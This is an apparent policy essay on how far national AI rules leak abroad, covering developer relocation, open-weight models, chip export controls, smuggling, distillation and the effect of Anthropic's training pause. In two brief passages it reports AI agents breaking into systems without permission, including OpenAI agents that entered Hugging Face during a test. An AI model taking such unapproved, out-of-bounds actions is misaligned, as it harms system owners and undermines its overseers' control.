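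Opponents of SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed, argued in 2024 that strict safety rules would drive frontier developers abroad, but this has not yet been shown. OpenAI has kept its headquarters in California under the milder SB 53, but this is a weak test because that law mostly requires what leading companies already did. Some developers are building data centres in the Gulf states, but those countries offer cheap energy and large investments, so it is hard to show that light AI rules attracted the developers.

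Frontier developers have strong ties to their present locations because they need specialised researchers, investors, huge amounts of electricity and export-controlled chips. If a rule applies where a model is trained, the leakage rates of 13% to 33% from cement, steel and British banking seem a reasonable starting range, with most of the leakage likely to appear in new data centres. If a rule applies to sales in a large market, relocation alone should cause almost no leakage.

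### Users who turn to foreign services

Users can move much faster than developers, as Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023 showed. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after ChatGPT became unavailable, then recovered long before the service returned. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose significantly in the same period.

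The recovery suggests that most of these programmers found a substitute within days, but it could have been a different AI product or their old way of working. It would count as leakage only if they used ChatGPT through a foreign connection or used another service outside the rule's reach. Programmers are also better than most people at finding alternatives. A block that barely inconveniences them may still keep most teenagers from using a service, which could be enough if the rule exists to protect teenagers.

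Blocks work better when they reach the companies between a service and its users. South Korea had DeepSeek's app removed from app stores, which stopped new downloads there without action against individual users. Payment companies and advertisers can also cut off a foreign service that charges money. A free website with no local staff is harder to reach. An early example is the "nudification" sites that were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban.

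### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. A restriction on the developer's service then no longer controls who uses the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. While governments were restricting the company's app, Microsoft and other American companies began offering R1 from their own servers. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the restriction's purpose. Italy and South Korea objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data, and a copy on an American or European server sends no data to China. If a government had wanted to keep the model's abilities out of reach, these copies would have almost completely defeated its restriction.

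The leakage formula fits open-weight models badly, because leakage can occur without a rise in activity abroad. One company can publish a model that people everywhere can then run in their own countries. Nobody knows how many do, so no leakage rate exists for this route. If a country forbids its developers from publishing powerful models, its companies can download foreign ones instead. The amount of leakage then depends on how far the best foreign open-weight model is behind the restricted ones.

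Meta's licence for the Llama models that it withheld from Europe denies rights to people and companies based in the EU, though it lets them use products that others have built with the models. A large company is unlikely to ignore these terms, because Meta could sue it. The law can also encourage developers to publish their models, since the AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

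A company that downloads a model must still follow rules on how it uses the model. A bank that scores customers with a downloaded model still answers to its national regulator, and a hospital is still liable to its patients. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which most people can only rent from a cloud company that keeps records and obeys local courts. Established businesses should therefore rarely evade rules on use. Criminals will much more often evade rules meant to keep an ability from them once a model with that ability is public, and a government can prevent this only by acting before publication.

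### Agents that shop for rules

AI agents could make regulatory arbitrage easier, since they can already compare suppliers, rent computing and fill in forms. An agent told to cut a company's costs might choose a server in a country with lighter rules, even if nobody asked it to avoid the law. No well-documented case of this seems to exist. The break-ins of summer 2026 show that agents can take steps their developers never approved, but those agents entered systems without permission, whereas arbitrage is usually legal.

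Activity could also move through the choice of legal form. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that software could lawfully control a company with no human in charge, and that such a company could quickly move to another country's legal system. LoPucki thought it virtually impossible for any one government to stop this, because governments compete for company registrations. Weak American checks on who owns a company make the worry more plausible. But a registered company cannot do much without a bank account, and banks usually want to know which person is responsible for the company.

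Legislators can limit this kind of arbitrage when they write a law. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together, so a company cannot get below the law's revenue threshold by splitting into subsidiaries.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI systems will search tax codes and financial regulations for loopholes, and may find many that no accountant has noticed. He added that governments could use the same systems to test a law before passing it. Whoever acts faster would then have the advantage, and companies can usually restructure faster than parliaments can amend a statute. A loophole may still fail, because many tax authorities can disregard an arrangement that has no real business purpose.

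### Would agents remove the frictions?

Agents reduce the cost of finding out where to move and doing the paperwork. They do much less to loosen a company's ties to its customers, staff and equipment, and an example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a rule makes 100 companies stop an activity at home unless they each pay €5 million to comply. Moving abroad costs each company €2 million in advice and paperwork, plus whatever it loses in customers, staff and equipment. Those losses vary by company and are spread evenly between zero and €10 million.

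| | Advice costs €2 million | Agents make advice free |
|---|---|---|
| Other losses from €0 to €10 million | 30 companies move | 50 move |
| Other losses from €0 to €4 million | 75 move | All 100 move |
| Rule follows the product into the home market | None move | None move |

In the first row, free advice raises the number of companies that move by two thirds, but half still stay. In the second row, where companies have weaker ties, free advice removes the last reason to stay. The third row is for companies assumed to want to keep selling at home, so moving would not save them the cost of complying. A government worried about agents can therefore do more by tying its rules to sales than by trying to make relocation difficult.

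AI agents would probably change the behaviour of small businesses most. A multinational bank already employs lawyers who compare rules across countries, so free advice adds little, but a company with ten employees has never been able to afford them. Past leakage rates come mainly from large companies, so they could be too low for an economy in which every small firm has this advice.

Cryptocurrency traders could already switch countries with almost no difficulty, yet Feinstein and Werbach found no measurable movement. This suggests that people tend to stay when a rule burdens them little, even if leaving is easy. Agents will matter more for rules that people badly want to avoid.

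Bitcoin mining, which uses specialised computers to process transactions, is a warning against relying too much on the need for chips and electricity to keep AI activity in place. Payments and legal liability are also commonly said to tie it down. China had about 44% of the world's mining capacity in May 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. After the government's crackdown, its recorded share fell to zero by July, but by January 2022 it had returned to about a fifth, apparently because miners had continued in secret. Others had shipped their machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan. Worldwide capacity roughly halved and then recovered within about half a year, so leakage eventually came close to 100%.

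Training a frontier model is harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines can run separately wherever power is cheap, while training usually requires many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, special cooling, and a large, reliable power supply. Few places can provide all this at short notice. Running a finished model is more like mining, because a company can spread the work over many smaller sites.

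Rules on payments and liability have been harder to escape by moving. *Crypto exchange's jurisdiction-shopping* describes exchanges that settled in places such as the Bahamas and Malta for their lax rules, with FTX as its main example. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was nevertheless tried and convicted in New York after the Bahamas extradited him. Binance pleaded guilty to American charges in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4 billion, largely because it had served American customers without following American law.

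Both companies had operated for years before prosecutors acted, and FTX's customers had already lost access to their money. Courts could later recover much of that money. Liability protects better against fraud and faulty products than against a company publishing a dangerous model from abroad, because courts could not recall the model.

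## What can one country's controls achieve alone?

Whether a restriction can work without foreign help depends partly on how much of the restricted activity moves abroad, but more on the type of harm. If half of the activity moves, the country may have solved its own problem completely, halfway or not at all, depending on the harm.

### Which harms stop at the border?

A country can deal with local harms on its own. If Spanish employers use software that rejects job applicants unfairly, Spain can stop this by regulating those employers, even if Brazil allows it.

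Other harms depend on how much of an activity happens worldwide, as climate change depends on total emissions. One example is telephone fraud with AI-generated voices, since the callers can reach victims in any country. A government that stops some of this fraud at the source helps everyone a little, even if the rest continues.

A single developer can cause a third type of harm. If one company publishes a model that can guide amateurs through making a pandemic virus, it hardly matters how many others held back. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983 with an island whose inhabitants each build the sea wall along their own land. Whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch of wall. For AI, the lowest stretch is the jurisdiction with the weakest restrictions among those able to build the dangerous system. Very few can build it now, so most countries'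 rules on training make little difference to this risk. That will change if the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling.

### Coverage, compliance and leakage

For harms that depend on total activity, three numbers give a rough estimate of what a national rule achieves:

effect = share covered × compliance × (1 − leakage)

The effect is the share of the world's activity that the rule removes. The share covered is the portion of the world's activity that the rule applies to, compliance is the fraction of that portion that stops, and leakage is the fraction of the stopped activity that reappears elsewhere.

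Suppose a country with 60% of the world's total of some activity bans it. If 90% of the activity there stops and 20% of what stopped reappears abroad, the world total falls by 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%. The fall would be 48% with perfect compliance, or 54% with the original compliance but no leakage. If a second country with another 20% of the activity joined the ban, the fall would be 58% at the original rates, and probably more, because the activity would have fewer countries to move to.

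The formula is a poor guide when one developer is enough to cause the disaster, but the size of its error depends on how likely each developer is to do so. In the next table, each of ten developers could independently cause a disaster, and a rule then stops four of them.

| Chance that each developer causes a disaster | Total risk with ten developers | Total risk with six |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 26% |
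| 50% | 99.9% | 98.4% |

In the first row, stopping 40% of the developers lowers the risk by about a third, close to what the formula suggests. In the second row, it barely lowers the risk. A national rule therefore does much more to prevent an accident that most developers will avoid anyway than to prevent a system that somebody is almost certain to build.

The formula has other weaknesses. It treats the three terms as independent, although a stricter rule may lower compliance and raise leakage. It also counts all activity as equally harmful, but developers who ignore a safety rule are probably more reckless than those who obey it.

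A government can influence AI development abroad by controlling something foreign developers need, by making its rules a condition of selling in its market, or by setting an example that others follow.

### Chips as a scarce input

Advanced AI needs chips that very few companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of equipment for making them. It also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

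Even so, the United States needed other countries' help to restrict chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other machines that are hard to replace. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. But Japan's wider controls took effect only in July 2023, and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up on older machines in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

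Chinese developers can get around the chip controls in three ways, and each affects a different term of the formula. Smuggling lowers compliance. Renting chips in data centres outside China has mostly been legal, so it lowers the share covered. Using chips from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei is a form of leakage.

Smuggled and rented chips both seem to be large sources of China's AI computing power. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that together they probably account for almost half of it. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, and its customers included Chinese companies such as Alibaba. American officials have investigated whether it also smuggled chips into China.

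Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Both estimates come from outside analysts and could be well off, but there is also technical evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models, though these traces do not show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them.

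The US government began to close the rental gap after the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). A new rule followed on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence.

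The threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance" equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power below the threshold from each of several unconnected ones. That would be enough to run finished models for customers, but would be awkward for training a frontier model.

American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. In May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. That year it stopped and then allowed sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier limits. In December it agreed to sales of the much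 stronger H200. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, but it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up in China.

China also controls scarce inputs. In October 2025 it announced strict export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend some of their newest export controls for a year. Control over an input is therefore less useful against a country that can retaliate by restricting another.

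The effect of the chip controls is hard to judge because nobody knows how good Chinese AI would be without them. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If that ratio covers the same chips as Grunewald's estimate, ending all smuggling and rental would raise it to around 16 to 1. The American lead in model quality is much smaller. American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

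The controls thus seem to limit how much AI China can run more than how capable its best model is. This helps against harms that depend on how much AI is running, and it matters for economic and military competition. It helps much less if a single capable model could cause a disaster.

### Training on American models' outputs

Chinese developers also use American models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's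 and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing products.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. People also disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of these sources is neutral, and the American official's explanation suits a government whose chip controls were supposed to keep the gap wide. A better test would come if American companies managed to block most distillation. If Chinese models kept pace anyway, distillation could not have been the main reason.

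The answer matters for export controls, because distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of computing power it never had. Parrack warns that the American lead is illusory if China can gain much of it by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods. Chip rules don't prevent this, so the government has to rely on AI companies to recognise suspicious customers and guard their systems. Parrack does not think the companies are on track to withstand a determined state.

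### Market access

The EU's influence abroad comes mainly from its market. The AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that offers an AI system in the EU or whose system's output is used there. This raises the share covered without any foreign parliament's consent. If a company then applies the same standard everywhere (the Brussels effect), the rule also reaches people outside the EU.

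A country's leverage over AI developers depends on how much its market is worth to them. A developer that earns €3 billion a year in a market will accept a rule that costs it less than that, including any sales it loses elsewhere, and will leave if the rule costs more. Siegmann and Anderljung add that strict rules can shrink the market. If compliance makes AI products worse or more expensive and customers buy far fewer of them, developers have less to lose by leaving.

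They expected the United States and China to have less influence of this kind than the EU. They thought the US was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU's. Companies often make separate products for China already, so Chinese rules seldom change what those companies sell elsewhere. Chinese companies' exports could still spread Chinese standards abroad, and Chinese open-weight models may already be doing this to some extent.

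Restricting market access does little to prevent harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in a test. A developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own research is not yet selling it, and a military laboratory may never sell its models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block internal training and use of frontier models as well as their release, although he expects contested judgement calls. Only a government with authority over the developer's staff and data centres could enforce such an order, and for frontier models that mostly means the United States or China.

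### Setting an example

Countries without a large market or a scarce input can still influence others by example, but the measured effects are small. In the carbon pricing model, Canada's example raised the chance that the United States would adopt a carbon price within ten years by 1.4 percentage points.

Even a much larger effect would do little if controls work only when every capable jurisdiction follows. Suppose two other jurisdictions each have a 10% chance of limiting some kind of training, and a first mover's law doubles this to 20%. The expected number of followers rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But if the two jurisdictions decide independently, the chance that both follow rises only from 1% to 4%.

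A law's content also affects whether others copy it. New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier developers within a year of California's SB 53, but SB 53 required fairly little of companies. CSIS found that the strictest American state bills failed while more modest ones passed. Legislators are now drawing on the core elements of the state laws for a possible federal bill. A first mover can therefore spread a modest rule quite quickly, but there is little evidence that strict limits spread by example alone.

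Companies can set an example too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

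This anecdote comes from someone with a strong interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If the best current safety practices are still inadequate, faster competition on safety does not make up for speeding up that race.

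### What does one developer's pause buy?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training its next model, giving other developers a new example to follow (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. It affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company delayed training mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

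The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The next table compares this effect with those of stronger measures that members of the group have modelled.

| Measure | Median or rough estimate of the delay |
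|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power | About a year for an "intelligence explosion" |

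The estimates for waiting periods assume developers keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment. The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would start the limit in January 2027.

In the model, the six-week delay achieves so little because research continues during it. Anthropic's staff and its existing AI systems can keep running experiments and improving methods, which then make the postponed training run more productive. Waiting periods have a similar weakness. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that researchers lose little by waiting, because the best system they may already use is only slightly behind the new one.

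The model also assumes that AI is already speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It forecasts that AI will probably be able to take over AI research completely during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. The model further assumes that computing power grows along a fixed path and that AI quickly gets better at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running.

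The last assumption matters a great deal. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI is much slower to learn whether a measured improvement is useful in practice, and this moves the date at which AI could do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The figure of 2 to 3 days therefore depends on one set of assumptions, and the true delay could be several times longer. It would still be much shorter than six weeks if most research continues.

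If the leading developer stops for a year and the next is three months behind, the world gains only about three months. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause by one company cannot gain more time than that. By the same logic, a pause by every American company could gain 6 to 12 months before China caught up. Lifland considers an international agreement necessary because he believes making the risks very small would take many years.

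One country's controls can achieve more alone if developers elsewhere depend on its developers' work. An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to copy. If the US official quoted by Reuters is right about distillation, this effect could be large, and leakage would be low or even negative.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind China for another reason. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which at equal capability might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety and still match China's pace later with a fraction of its own computing power. But this works only while the chip controls remain effective, and smuggling and rental have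 already weakened them.

### Can a pause be a signal?

A pause can also change what others believe. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. On this view, a pause could be worthwhile even if it directly gained almost no time. But Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

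A signal is convincing only if the sender gives something up to send it and others can check it. Anthropic's delay is weak on both counts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. This is speculation, but outsiders can't rule it out. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns by AI companies, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

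Anthropic has made much the same point, saying that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

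Larsen and Dean propose one such tool, in which companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it spends on developing new capabilities from 64% to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. A foreign government that trusted the auditor could then see that the company had slowed down, without relying on its chief executive's word.
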